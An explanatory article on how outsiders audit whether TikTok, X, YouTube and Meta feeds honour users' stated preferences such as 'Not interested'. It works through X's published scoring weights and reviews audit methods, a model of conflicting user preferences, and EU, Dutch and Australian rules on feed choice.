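# Auditing whether recommender systems follow users' stated preferences

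## What users tell a feed and how outsiders test it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the videos on TikTok's For You page, the posts in X's main feed or the suggestions beside a YouTube video. People can tell these systems what they want by following accounts, liking posts, pressing "Not interested", filtering out words and, since 2026, typing instructions in ordinary language. Outside researchers test whether the feed then changes as the user asked, usually without seeing the code, training data or logs.

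A TikTok user who is tired of cooking videos can press "Not interested" on one of them. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that this button is in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video. If another cooking video comes up a few swipes later and she watches it for forty seconds, TikTok now has both a request for less cooking and a record of cooking keeping her attention, and its ranking has to balance the two.

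Watching a video and pressing the button to reject it are both ambiguous signals. A user may watch a cooking video because the dish appeals to her, or because she put the phone down to answer the door. Rejecting a video can also look a little like watching it, because the button is in a menu and takes time to find. When Kaplan and colleagues ran automated accounts on TikTok, the accounts skipped a video by leaving it within two seconds, and few people can find the button that fast. The button may also cover less than the user intends. She may want to reject cooking videos in general, but Grover and Wang, two product heads at TikTok, have described the button as a way to skip future videos from a particular creator or with a particular sound, which would leave other cooks' videos in her feed.

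### Signals and preferences

An explicit signal is a deliberate act that a user directs at the system or an account, such as a follow, a like or a press of "Not interested". An implicit signal is behaviour that the system records without the user deliberately reporting it, such as watch time or skipping. TikTok uses both. *Control your scroll*, a one-page TikTok guide from the New Zealand online safety organisation Netsafe, lists likes, comments, shares, favourites, follows, viewing time, whether the user finished the video and what she searched for. It also lists content that people with similar interests enjoyed, so part of a user's feed depends on strangers, whose behaviour she can't change with her own controls.

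A stated preference is what a user says she wants, through a control, a setting, a written instruction or a survey answer. A revealed preference is what a company or researcher infers she wants from what she does. Explicit signals mostly match stated preferences and implicit signals mostly match revealed ones, but the like is an exception. A like is deliberate, and the user may well mean "more of this", yet platforms also count it as engagement, along with clicks and viewing time. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, defines engagement as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. That correlation is an assumption, and it may be false for the cooking video.

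Someone who asks for less cooking content and then watches it may have a weak will, or may have given an answer that flatters her. A test of whether a feed follows stated preferences doesn't need to settle which preference is the real one. It only checks whether the feed changed in the way the company said its control would change it. Companies do tend to favour behaviour over stated preferences, though. In 2020, TikTok advised users that the best way to shape the feed was to "simply use and enjoy the app", as Kaplan and colleagues note.

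### From candidate posts to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the best worked example because it is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code. X filters twice, once before the predictions and once near the end, whereas textbooks give the order as gather, predict, score, filter, display. X (2026) describes the stages in the notes to its 15 May 2026 release.

When a user opens the For You feed, the software loads her recent actions and the list of accounts she follows, then gathers candidate posts from two sources. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from the accounts she follows. A machine-learning model called Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. It converts her profile and history into a list of numbers and does the same for each post. It then multiplies each of her numbers by the post's corresponding number, adds the results, and keeps the posts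 with the highest totals. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report on the larger release X made in August 2026, puts the starting pool in the millions.

The first filter then removes duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing a word she has muted.

For each post that survives, Phoenix estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply, repost, click, linger, or follow the author, and also how likely she is to press "Not interested", mute, block or report. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the Grok-1 model of its sister company xAI. It compares each post with her history and ignores the other candidates, so a post's score does not depend on what else is in the batch. A simple sum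 then turns the predictions into one number:

Score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, reports and "Not interested" have negative ones. This is engagement-based ranking, which orders items by how likely the user is to react to them, with unwelcome reactions subtracted. The software then lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears and of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It sorts the posts by score, takes the top of the list, removes deleted posts, spam and gore, and displays the rest.

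Following an account can affect its posts at several of these points. It adds them to the candidates and exempts them from the reduction applied to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In the August code that Antipov describes, it also loosens the last filter, because some safety labels hide a post only from people who don't follow its author. Posts from a followed account still need a high enough score to appear. A like acts only through the user's history, where it changes both what Phoenix retrieves and what it predicts. A block removes an account's posts at the first filter, so they stay out of the feed even if the user is predicted to engage with them.

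Although pressing "Not interested" is a direct request, it is not in X's list of filters. Instead, the model uses each press to estimate who else would press the button, and on which posts. Antipov reports that, according to X's code comments, a reaction mostly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and a negative reaction counts toward ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed. Testers can't judge whether the button worked by whether the rejected post disappears, because X removes posts the user has already seen anyway. They need to examine the posts that appear afterwards.

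TikTok and YouTube have published nothing comparable. In *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024) think YouTube probably still works in two stages, picking candidates based on the user's history and context and then ranking them. That is a reasonable guess, but it would be unwise to assume that TikTok or YouTube shares more than this general design with X.

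### Hard rules and soft signals

A hard rule, such as a block, removes every item that meets a condition, whatever its score. A soft signal, such as "Not interested", changes a prediction, so an item that does well on the other predictions can still appear. A single post from a blocked account therefore shows that the block did not work, but a single cooking video after a user presses "Not interested" shows very little. To test a soft signal, a tester has to count many videos and compare them with the feed of an account that never pressed the button.

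| Control | What it does | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | Makes an account's posts candidates | Soft: they still compete on score |
| Like | Adds to the history behind the predictions | Soft |
| Dislike | Rejects a single video on YouTube | Presumably soft |
| "Not interested" | Feeds the predictions on X; covers creators and sounds in TikTok's description | Soft on X, undisclosed on TikTok |
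| "Don't recommend channel" | Names one YouTube channel to leave out | Hard, if the wording holds |
| Block or mute | Removes an account's posts on X before scoring | Hard |
| Keyword filter | Removes items containing chosen words | Hard for words, loose for topics |
| Topic slider | Makes a topic more or less frequent on TikTok | Soft |
| Reset | Sets past signals aside for new recommendations | Neither: it changes the input |
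| Chronological feed | Shows posts from followed accounts, newest first | Hard: it replaces the ranking |
| Written instruction | Gives the system a request in the user's own words | Either, depending on the design |

Keyword filters remove videos outright, but only when the accompanying text contains a listed word. A user who is tired of cooking videos could filter "cooking" and still see someone frying onions if the video has no caption or hashtag. Kaplan and colleagues found that many TikTok videos have no hashtags in their description. To narrow this gap, TikTok now uses AI to extend a user's list, according to Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't)*, so a filter on "remodeling" may also catch "renovations". The filter then covers more videos, but neither the user nor a tester knows exactly which words trigger it.

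TikTok announced its topic slider, Manage Topics, in June 2025. It covered more than ten popular topics, and the company warned that the settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely" (TikTok, 2025). Finding some sport in the feed of a user who turned sport down therefore doesn't show that TikTok broke a promise.

Grover and Wang said that TikTok's refresh resets a feed to what someone who had just signed up would see, and that new interactions shape it from there. Salvatore, an interviewee of the Mozilla Foundation, disputes that this is a fresh start, saying that TikTok deletes no data, serves new material for a while and can return to the old interests later. If that is right, the reset would pass a test that stopped after an hour but might fail one that ran for a month.

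A feed might treat a written instruction such as "No posts about the election" as a filter, or might use it only to slightly adjust a set of predictions. The user sees the same text box in both cases.

### Testing from outside

An algorithm audit systematically tests a system by feeding it chosen inputs and recording its outputs. Researchers can use automated test accounts, or sock puppets, which a script runs with fixed behaviour, such as watching every cooking video and skipping all others. Volunteers can also use a browser extension to share what appears on their own screens. In a data donation, users download their records from a platform and give them to researchers, which became much easier when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Researchers also survey people about what they saw and whether they wanted it. If code is published, researchers can read, and sometimes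 run, parts of the system themselves.

Howard and colleagues divide the evaluation of recommender systems into observation, experiment and self-report, and only experiments can show that one thing caused another. Donated records may show that a user pressed "Not interested" in March and saw fewer cooking videos in April, but she may also have stopped watching them. Automated accounts can separate the two effects, since the researcher controls everything the account does. However, bots may be shown a feed so unlike the one people get "as to be meaningless", an objection described in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). Volunteers provide data from real users' feeds, but people willing to install an auditing extension are unlikely to be typical.

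How much of a recommender system outsiders can inspect varies by platform, and for X it changed during 2026. X's January release left out the weights, the trained model and the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) and thought it made an audit impossible. X has since released much of what was missing. In May it added a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run, and in August it added the weights and the code that trains the full model. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told the news site TechCrunch that outsiders can now run some of the systems themselves, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. However, they have to run them on synthetic data. X has not released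 the real users' histories from which the production model learned what pressing "Not interested" predicts.

Outsiders see less on other platforms. For YouTube, Lahsaini and colleagues write that they lack a thorough understanding of the algorithm, access to the full set of videos it chooses from, and information about how users respond to its suggestions. AlgorithmWatch notes that only the company knows who its users are, so nobody else can draw a representative sample of them. Insiders' knowledge is also limited. A Facebook employee once admitted that the company had not known how a change to its news feed would turn out.

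Even without secrecy, nobody could run exactly the same test twice, because a feed depends on everything the account has done before and on what other users are doing now. Kaplan and colleagues partly solve this by giving several TikTok accounts the same viewing history and then having each behave differently at the same time, although the feeds of identical accounts still differ by chance.

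## How engagement scoring can outweigh a stated preference

In a feed ranked by predicted reactions, a user's request usually becomes one term in a sum, and the other terms can add up to more. Outsiders could first put numbers on this on 31 March 2023, when Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code and, separately, the weights in its scoring formula. No major platform had published such a formula before, according to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

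Three of the weights are enough to see how it worked. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that reproduces the formula, gives 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback, which included requests to see less of something. Leaving out the other reactions:

Score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 74 × P(negative feedback)

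Here P(like) is the predicted probability of a like, and so on. Published accounts disagree about the reply weight. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. A retweet had a weight of 1, so this is double the figure above. The higher number probably comes from the first version of the file, which Twitter had already changed once by the time Narayanan wrote.

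### A friend's post against a stranger's

Suppose the posts being ranked for a user include holiday photos from a friend she follows and a stranger's post insulting her home town. The model predicts a 10% chance that she will like the photos and a 1% chance that she will reply to them. For the insult, it predicts a 3% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply (she may well argue), and a 0.2% chance of negative feedback.

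| Predicted reaction | Friend's photos | Stranger's insult |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.050 | 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 |
| Reply | 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.135 | 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.540 |
| Negative feedback | 0 | 0.002 × −74 = −0.148 |
| Score | 0.185 | 0.407 |

The insult ranks first because of the replies, although she chose to follow the friend and is three times as likely to like the photos. Without the negative term, the insult would lead by 0.370. Dividing that by 74 gives 0.005, so the order flips only when the predicted chance of negative feedback is above 0.5%, or one in 200.

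Now suppose she presses "Not interested" on a few posts of this kind, and the model doubles its estimate from 0.2% to 0.4%. The insult's score drops to 0.259, but the post still ranks first. Her request changed the model's prediction, but someone looking only at the top of her feed would conclude that the button did nothing.

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react to a post, not the number of reactions it has already received. After X published new weights in August 2026, people divided the weight of a report by the weight of a like and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction to the code the next day, Antipov reports. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. The same is true of "Not interested", to a lesser degree. A weight of −74 therefore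 doesn't tell a user how much her own press will achieve. That depends on how far the press changes the prediction for the next post, an effect the model has learned and the formula doesn't contain.

### The same posts under newer weights

The weights that X published on 13 August 2026 were 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, −43.2 for "Not interested", −58.8 for muting the author, −31.2 for a block and −234 for a report. X also multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. With the same predictions as before, the friend's photos score 0.100. The insult scores 0.129 before the reduction and 0.096 after it, so the photos rank slightly higher. The chance of "Not interested" at which the two posts score the same falls from 0.5% to about 0.19%.

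The photos score much higher if the friend follows her back. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the August code, X raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, which would bring the photos' score to 0.25. But the bonus depends on how likely she is to reply. For a friend whose posts she reads and likes but almost never answers, with a reply chance of 0.1%, it adds only 0.015. According to the walk-through, replies and reposts from followed accounts also get the same 0.75 as posts from strangers, so following an account exempts only its original posts from the reduction.

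In this comparison, a modest change of weights was enough to reverse the order of the two posts, without any change in what the user wanted or did. The comparison does not show that X now respects follows more than Twitter did, because the 2023 calculation leaves out whatever Twitter did to the score afterwards, and a newer model would make different predictions about the same two posts.

One addition since 2023 works against stated preferences more directly. Narayanan was pleased that Twitter apparently did not predict how long a user would pause over a post, because people pause over things they would never choose to recommend. The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each second the model predicts the user will spend on a post. If the model's output is in plain seconds, which the developer warns may not be the case, ten more predicted seconds add 0.04, nearly enough to cancel the penalty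 for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will mark the post "Not interested".

X keeps changing its scoring weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of the chatbot Claude, gives the weight of "Not interested" as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. Mick concludes that the button now lowers a post's score more. That is true in absolute terms, but X also raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708, so one "Not interested" went from offsetting about 86 likes in August to about 79 now. These figures come from a single user's reading, but anyone can check them against the repository, and the changes are a good reason to date every audit of X to the month.

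### Why a request loses force

Users state preferences far less often than they watch videos. Someone who watches TikTok for half an hour a day, at twenty seconds a video, produces about 630 viewing times a week. If she also presses "Not interested" once a week, the system receives one refusal in the same period. A model trained on millions of such users has far more data for predicting what holds people's attention than for predicting what they will refuse, so its estimates of refusal are likely to be less accurate.

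A request can also be narrower than the user meant, as with TikTok's button, and X's formula has no term for a topic. When a user rejects a post about an election, the model has to infer whether she objected to the election, the author, the tone or seeing a fifth such post that morning. If it attributes the rejection to the author, other people's election posts keep nearly the same scores. Asking for more of a topic is easier because she can follow it, and X loads her followed topics and her history before it gathers any posts. To see less of a topic, she can mute particular words, or reject posts and hope the model infers why.

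What a user does after pressing "Not interested" can also weaken its effect. X's model works from her recent actions and a longer-lasting set of numbers it has learned about her. If the list of recent actions has a limited length, each new like or click pushes older actions towards the end, and a "Not interested" from March may be gone by June. Outsiders can't check this because X has not published how it builds the list, according to *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the gaps in the August release. Even if the "Not interested" stays on the list, a month of watching the same subject gives the model a lot of newer evidence that she likes it. Researchers call the return of unwanted content a relapse and have measured it on TikTok.

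Finally, a company's own testing can favor engagement over stated preferences. Engineers normally choose between two versions of a ranking system with an A/B test, in which they give each version to a random group of users and compare how much the groups use the app and how many people come back. If one version made "Not interested" remove a topic for a month, viewing time would fall among users who rejected the topic but would have kept watching it. That version might well lose the test, even if no one at the company decided to ignore users.

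The length of the test matters too. In *Notifications* (2022), Facebook's analytics team described an experiment that sent some people far fewer notifications. Their use of the app dropped at first, but over about a year it recovered and then rose above its old level. A test of a few weeks would have led Facebook to reject the change. Following users' requests might increase use just as slowly, or might never increase it, and a short test can't show which.

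### Reading the code as an audit

X's code releases in 2026 made reading the code a more serious audit method than it was in 2023, when outsiders had the formula but could not run the model. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Elon Musk promised on 10 January to publish the new ranking code within seven days, followed by monthly releases and notes for developers. X published releases in January, May and August, then smaller updates through the autumn.

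Accounts of these releases use "weights" for two different things. The scoring formula's weights are a few dozen numbers that engineers choose, and X published them in August. The trained model's weights are the far more numerous values that Phoenix has learned from users' behaviour, and *What's missing* lists the ones in live use among the things X did not release. The small trained version from May has only two layers and describes each item with 256 numbers. A tester can run it to see how a "Not interested" affects its predictions, but can only guess whether the full model responds the same way.

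Reading the code is most useful for checking hard rules. It shows that X removes posts from blocked accounts before scoring anything and reduces the scores of strangers' posts by a quarter. Tests with automated accounts couldn't establish either rule as clearly, however many accounts they used. Reading the code can also help testers avoid a flawed experiment. According to the developer's walk-through, X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and can build the next feed from them without running the model again. A tester who presses "Not interested" and refreshes immediately may therefore get a feed that X scored before the press, and wrongly record that the button failed. Waiting longer than three minutes avoids this problem.

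The effect of soft signals depends on what the model has learned. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, pointed out in January that earlier versions of the code openly contained a preference for Musk's posts. Now that a trained model selects posts, any bias would be in its learned values, where a reader of the source code can't find it. X has published the algorithm but not the data. Narayanan argued in 2023 that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two that share an algorithm but learned from different data.

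He did conclude from the formula that users could improve their feeds by spending some time on negative feedback, given its high weight. That was a reasonable hope, but it doesn't follow from the weight alone. As in the example of the friend and the stranger, the effect depends on how much a few presses raise the predicted chance of negative feedback on similar posts, which the published formula doesn't specify.

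The public code also doesn't fully show which settings are live. Some of X's parameters differ between experimental groups, so two users can get different rankings from the same code at the same time. Mick found new labels for posts that fish for replies, which are meant to remove those posts' reply points. The final switch for this is missing from the public code, so although Mick thinks it is probably on, and may be right, no one can confirm that by reading the code.

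Even a complete release would not show whether X runs the code it publishes. Musk said on 15 July 2026 that he would invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That check would be valuable, and nobody can do it from GitHub. Software can also have unintended faults. The same week, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed a fault that may have been filling people's main feeds with accounts they didn't follow. Measurements of the effect of follows on X that June may therefore reflect the fault.

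X designed the August release mainly for people who post. It wanted them to be able to find out "whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to the announcement quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). The tool released with the code shows users the labels on their own accounts and posts, but it doesn't show them what effect pressing "Not interested" had.

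A recommender's code is most useful for deciding what to test. Auditors might infer from it that a mutual follow should matter more than a one-way follow, or that a mute should take effect at once and "Not interested" only gradually. To find out whether that happens, they need to run accounts and count what appears in those accounts' feeds.

### A user of two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, first published in 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan examine a conflict within the user, rather than between the user's request and the scoring formula. They ask what would happen if a platform wanted to make its users better off but could observe only their behaviour.

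Their model gives the user two sets of preferences, called system 1 and system 2 after the psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking. System 1 preferences are impulsive responses to whatever is on the screen. System 2 preferences reflect what the time is worth to her, including what else she could be doing. The platform shows her one item after another. If an item appeals to her system 1 preferences, she continues to the next one, even if her system 2 preferences favor leaving. If it doesn't, she stays or leaves according to her system 2 preferences.

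A stripped-down case shows the trouble. Let p be the chance that an item grabs system 1, and suppose that system 2 would leave at the first opportunity. She sees one item for certain, a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on, which gives an average of

1 + p + p² + … = 1 / (1 − p)

She watches two videos on average when p is 0.5 and ten when p is 0.9. If the platform replaces the first kind of video with the second, its records show five times as much viewing, although in her own considered judgement she has lost more of her evening. It would be natural to infer from the records that she likes the new videos much better, since a user who watched ten videos because each was worth her time could leave exactly the same records.

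In this model, whether maximising engagement does harm depends on which videos are available. If the videos that are hardest to stop watching are also the ones she values most, the platform can maximise viewing time and serve her well. If they are different videos, maximising viewing time makes her worse off, and the platform cannot tell this from its data. System 2 has one drastic remedy, which is to stop opening the app. A platform that tracks whether people return will therefore learn more than one that counts only minutes, but only after some of them have left.

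Controls matter in this model because they let users act on their system 2 preferences without quitting. Some controls do this better than others. A user might press "Not interested" out of brief irritation, which looks a lot like system 1, while someone who opens the settings to turn a topic down, or types out what she wants, has probably thought about it. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often the two systems disagree on any real platform, but there is some evidence that they do. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that, among 715 X users, posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts in line with them.

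Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that considered preferences (system 2) are the ones that count. A platform can reasonably dispute this, because people describe themselves as they would like to be, and someone who says she wants long documentaries may be happier with cooking videos. It is harder to dispute that viewing time alone can't show which preference the platform has satisfied.

### The case for following behaviour

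Platforms say that they aim for more than attention. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes Facebook's goal as showing people posts that they "find valuable". The companies argue that behaviour is the best available guide to that value, because every user supplies it with every swipe, it stays up to date, and it covers subjects that no one would think to put in a settings menu. Few people use feedback buttons, those who do may be unusual, and a button can be pressed by accident. A system that treated every press as a permanent instruction might suppress a whole subject because of one dull video.

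Many users evidently like feeds ranked by prediction, or at least stay for them. In a 2019 post for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, Twitter reported that its usage figures and user surveys both showed people were more satisfied, and more likely to come back, when it ranked the timeline. In autumn 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023).

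But both comparisons were between a ranked feed and an unranked one. A user who turns down cooking videos wants a feed ranked by the same predictions but adjusted for her request, which neither study tested. The two-minds model would also predict the fall in time spent if the ranked feed were harder to put down, so the fall doesn't show which feed served people better. Twitter's surveys are more relevant to that question, although its post gave no figures for them.

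The best overview of the alternatives is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), in which Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues collected the public evidence after a day-long workshop with experts from industry and academia. A non-engagement signal is any signal other than ordinary use of the app, such as a rating of an item's quality or a user's answer to a survey question about whether a post was worth seeing. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people come back more, which is the platforms' main claim. They also found that adding quality ratings and survey answers about individual items can raise retention further. If that holds widely, companies can take users' stated preferences into account without reducing retention.

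Research on user controls has found that few people use them, as the companies say, but that the choices people make with them agree well with measures of quality and with what users say in surveys. The buttons therefore provide good information about only a small part of the feed. A platform can use prediction to fill in the rest, as YouTube does with surveys. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering there, explained in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

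X's formula also learns from presses of "Not interested", which helps the many users who never press the button. It can still serve the user who does press it poorly, because the system treats her press as one more example to learn from when she may have thought she was giving an instruction. A platform could use her press to improve its predictions for others and also apply it firmly to her own feed. This would work even if few people press the button, since obeying one user's request requires no data from anyone else.

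The overview also describes limits to non-engagement signals. Changes in ranking can affect how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but they seldom shift broad measures like satisfaction or well-being enough to guide engineers' decisions. A company that replaced retention with a measure of user happiness would usually see that measure barely change in a test of normal size.

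*Better Feeds* (2025), a report by recommender-system experts published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, addresses the problem of slow effects. It argues that platforms should rank for long-term user value, meaning what people want on reflection, and that a chronological feed or a ban on personalisation is too blunt. It recommends that platforms disclose the data and weights behind their rankings and the measures they use to judge their product teams, and offer settings that users can find and the system follows. It also recommends that platforms exclude some users from ranking changes for a year or more, publish how those users fare compared with everyone else, and let independent auditors check the results. Outside researchers can't run such an experiment because only the platform can decide which version of its ranking a user gets.

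## Turning a platform's promise into a question that can be tested

Outsiders can check whether a feed does what the company told users it would, even though they can't run the company's internal experiments. "The feed follows my preferences" is too vague to check, so a tester first has to specify four things: the signal the user gives, the outcome that should change, the comparison that would reveal a change, and how long the platform has to make the change.

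"Does TikTok respect 'Not interested'?" is too vague to answer. A tester could ask instead whether an account that marks every cooking video "Not interested" for a day is shown at least a quarter fewer cooking videos the next day than an account with the same history that skipped them. Someone else may think a quarter is too lenient or a day too short, but they would both know what they disagree about. Testers should write these choices down before collecting any data, because afterwards they can usually find one measure on which the feed did well and another on which it did badly.

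Changing only the outcome an audit measures can reverse its result. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less with a chronological one. The chronological feed fails an audit that measures time spent but easily passes one that measures the share of posts from accounts the user chose to follow.

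### One press, three readings

Suppose a user presses "Not interested" on a video of a man making carbonara. She may be rejecting that video, that man or cooking in general. To test the button, a researcher can press it on one account, skip the video on a second account with the same history, and count what appears in, say, the next 100 videos on each.

| What the press might mean | What the tester counts | Account that pressed | Account that skipped |
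|---|---|---|---|
| "Not this video" | The carbonara video | 0 | 0 |
| "Not this creator" | Other videos by the same man | 0 | 3 |
| "Not this topic" | Cooking videos | 19 | 20 |

The button worked if it means "not this video", since the carbonara video never came back. If it means "not this topic", the button failed in the same feed, because chance could easily produce a gap of one video. Even the first result is weak evidence that the button worked, because the account that skipped the video didn't see it again either. Only the count of the man's other videos suggests that pressing the button had an effect, and three videos are too few to be sure.

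Companies tend to prefer a narrower reading, and YouTube objected to the broad one when the Mozilla Foundation tested its buttons. The objection has some merit, since a platform hasn't promised to remove a topic if its button doesn't mention one. The broad reading also has no clear boundary, because a restaurant review might or might not count as cooking. But few people would open a menu just to avoid seeing the same video twice. A tester who counts results under all three readings can report which promise the platform kept without deciding what every user meant.

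### Where the promises come from

Most users know only the wording of the button. "Don't recommend channel" is fairly precise because it specifies what should disappear and has no end date, so a single later recommendation from that channel counts as a violation. "Not interested" leaves open what the user is not interested in and for how long.

Help pages and company announcements fill some of these gaps, often by describing a weaker effect than the button suggests. TikTok warns that its topic slider won't eliminate any topic, so a tester should check whether a topic becomes less common after the user turns it down, not whether it disappears. Companies can reword these pages at any time, so the tester needs a dated copy of the version that was online during the test. If the button and the help page suggest different things, both are worth testing, because a feed that matches only the help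 page may work as its engineers intended and still mislead most of the people who press the button.

The law is the third source. In the EU, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change or influence them. Platforms must identify the most significant criteria and explain their relative importance. If a platform offers several options for ordering a feed, Article 27(3) also requires a control that lets users select and change their preferred option at any time. Users must be able to reach this control directly and easily from the part of the service where the ranking happens.

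Article 38 also requires the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option without profiling in each of their recommender systems. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict her interests.

Neither article specifies how much a feed must change after someone presses "Not interested". Article 27 requires a company to describe its controls, and a tester can then check the description. Article 38 sets a firmer but limited standard, because a feed can do without profiling and still not take into account whom the user follows. According to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*, TikTok said in 2023 that its European feeds without personalisation would show popular local and global videos, and it described its chronological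 Following and Friends feeds separately. A user who picked the feed of popular videos might see no one she follows.

One way to test for profiling is to give two accounts in the same city opposite viewing histories, switch both to the option without profiling, and compare their feeds. If one still gets football and the other still gets make-up tutorials, the platform is probably using their histories. Matching feeds would suggest that it isn't, but the system could still be using something the test didn't vary. To rule that out, researchers would need the platform's own records, which some can request under Article 40.

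### Whether a choice of feed must last

The DSA lets users change their option at any time, but it doesn't specify how long a choice lasts if they leave it alone. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on this question in October 2025, in a case that the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom had brought against Meta a month earlier.

Facebook and Instagram already had a feed without profiling, but the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved between sections. Bits of Freedom (2025) also complained that Meta had hidden the alternative behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as their messages.

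The court agreed. Fabbri (2026) sets out its reasoning in *Ineffective by design*, an analysis for the DSA Observatory. Users choose the other feed deliberately, and the judges did not accept that moving to another section was a deliberate decision to undo that choice. They wrote that making people choose again at every visit "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. They found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. They also held that the automatic return was a dark pattern, a manipulative design that the DSA prohibits, as CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* explains.

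Meta had two weeks to make the choice permanent for users in the Netherlands or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The company argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch election that month and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that accepting both arguments would have meant the order never took effect.

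Meta had an extension to the end of December and changed the apps on 6 January 2026. About 4% of users kept the old interface until at least mid-March, a delay Meta said it needed to fix bugs. An auditor whose only test account was in that 4% would have concluded that Meta was ignoring the court.

According to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta dropped its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing and contested only procedural points, such as whether the case was urgent. The appeal court upheld the ruling in March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta then went to the Dutch Supreme Court, which examines only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The court had not ruled when Fabbri wrote at the end of July. If Meta wins, the Netherlands could return to the version of the feed that the rest of the EU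 still has.

The Amsterdam order is unusually easy to test because it leaves little undefined. The signal is the user's choice of feed, and the outcome is the feed that appears, which must match that choice until the user changes it. Anyone with a Dutch account can test this by choosing a feed, closing the app and opening it again the next morning.

Part of the judges' reasoning might also apply to "Not interested", which they did not consider. Opening the Reels tab is not a request for profiling, and similarly, watching a cooking video after rejecting several does not clearly withdraw the earlier request. A platform would reasonably reply that watching a video is better evidence of a person's interests than changing tabs.

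### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia is about to require something similar. Under the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), a plan announced on 8 September, social media platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the law behind the plan, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026).

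No app has to offer the choice yet. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the act lets the communications minister, Anika Wells, set rules on which services it covers and how the controls must work, and her department is still consulting on those rules. The government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider act. The Senate can strike down the minister's rules, and the opposition has promised to repeal the whole act if it wins the 2028 election.

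In its announcement, the government said whose posts people will see but, as GeekRadar notes, not how the platform will order them. Depending on the rules, a platform might therefore rank followed accounts' posts by predicted engagement and still comply. Some reports, including *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs* (Hutchinson, 2026), go further than the announcement and describe the plan as a right to a chronological default. According to The Nightly's *Social media laws*, Wells has said that the algorithm won't be an "opt-in" default, so people who ignore the notification will presumably keep their personalised feeds.

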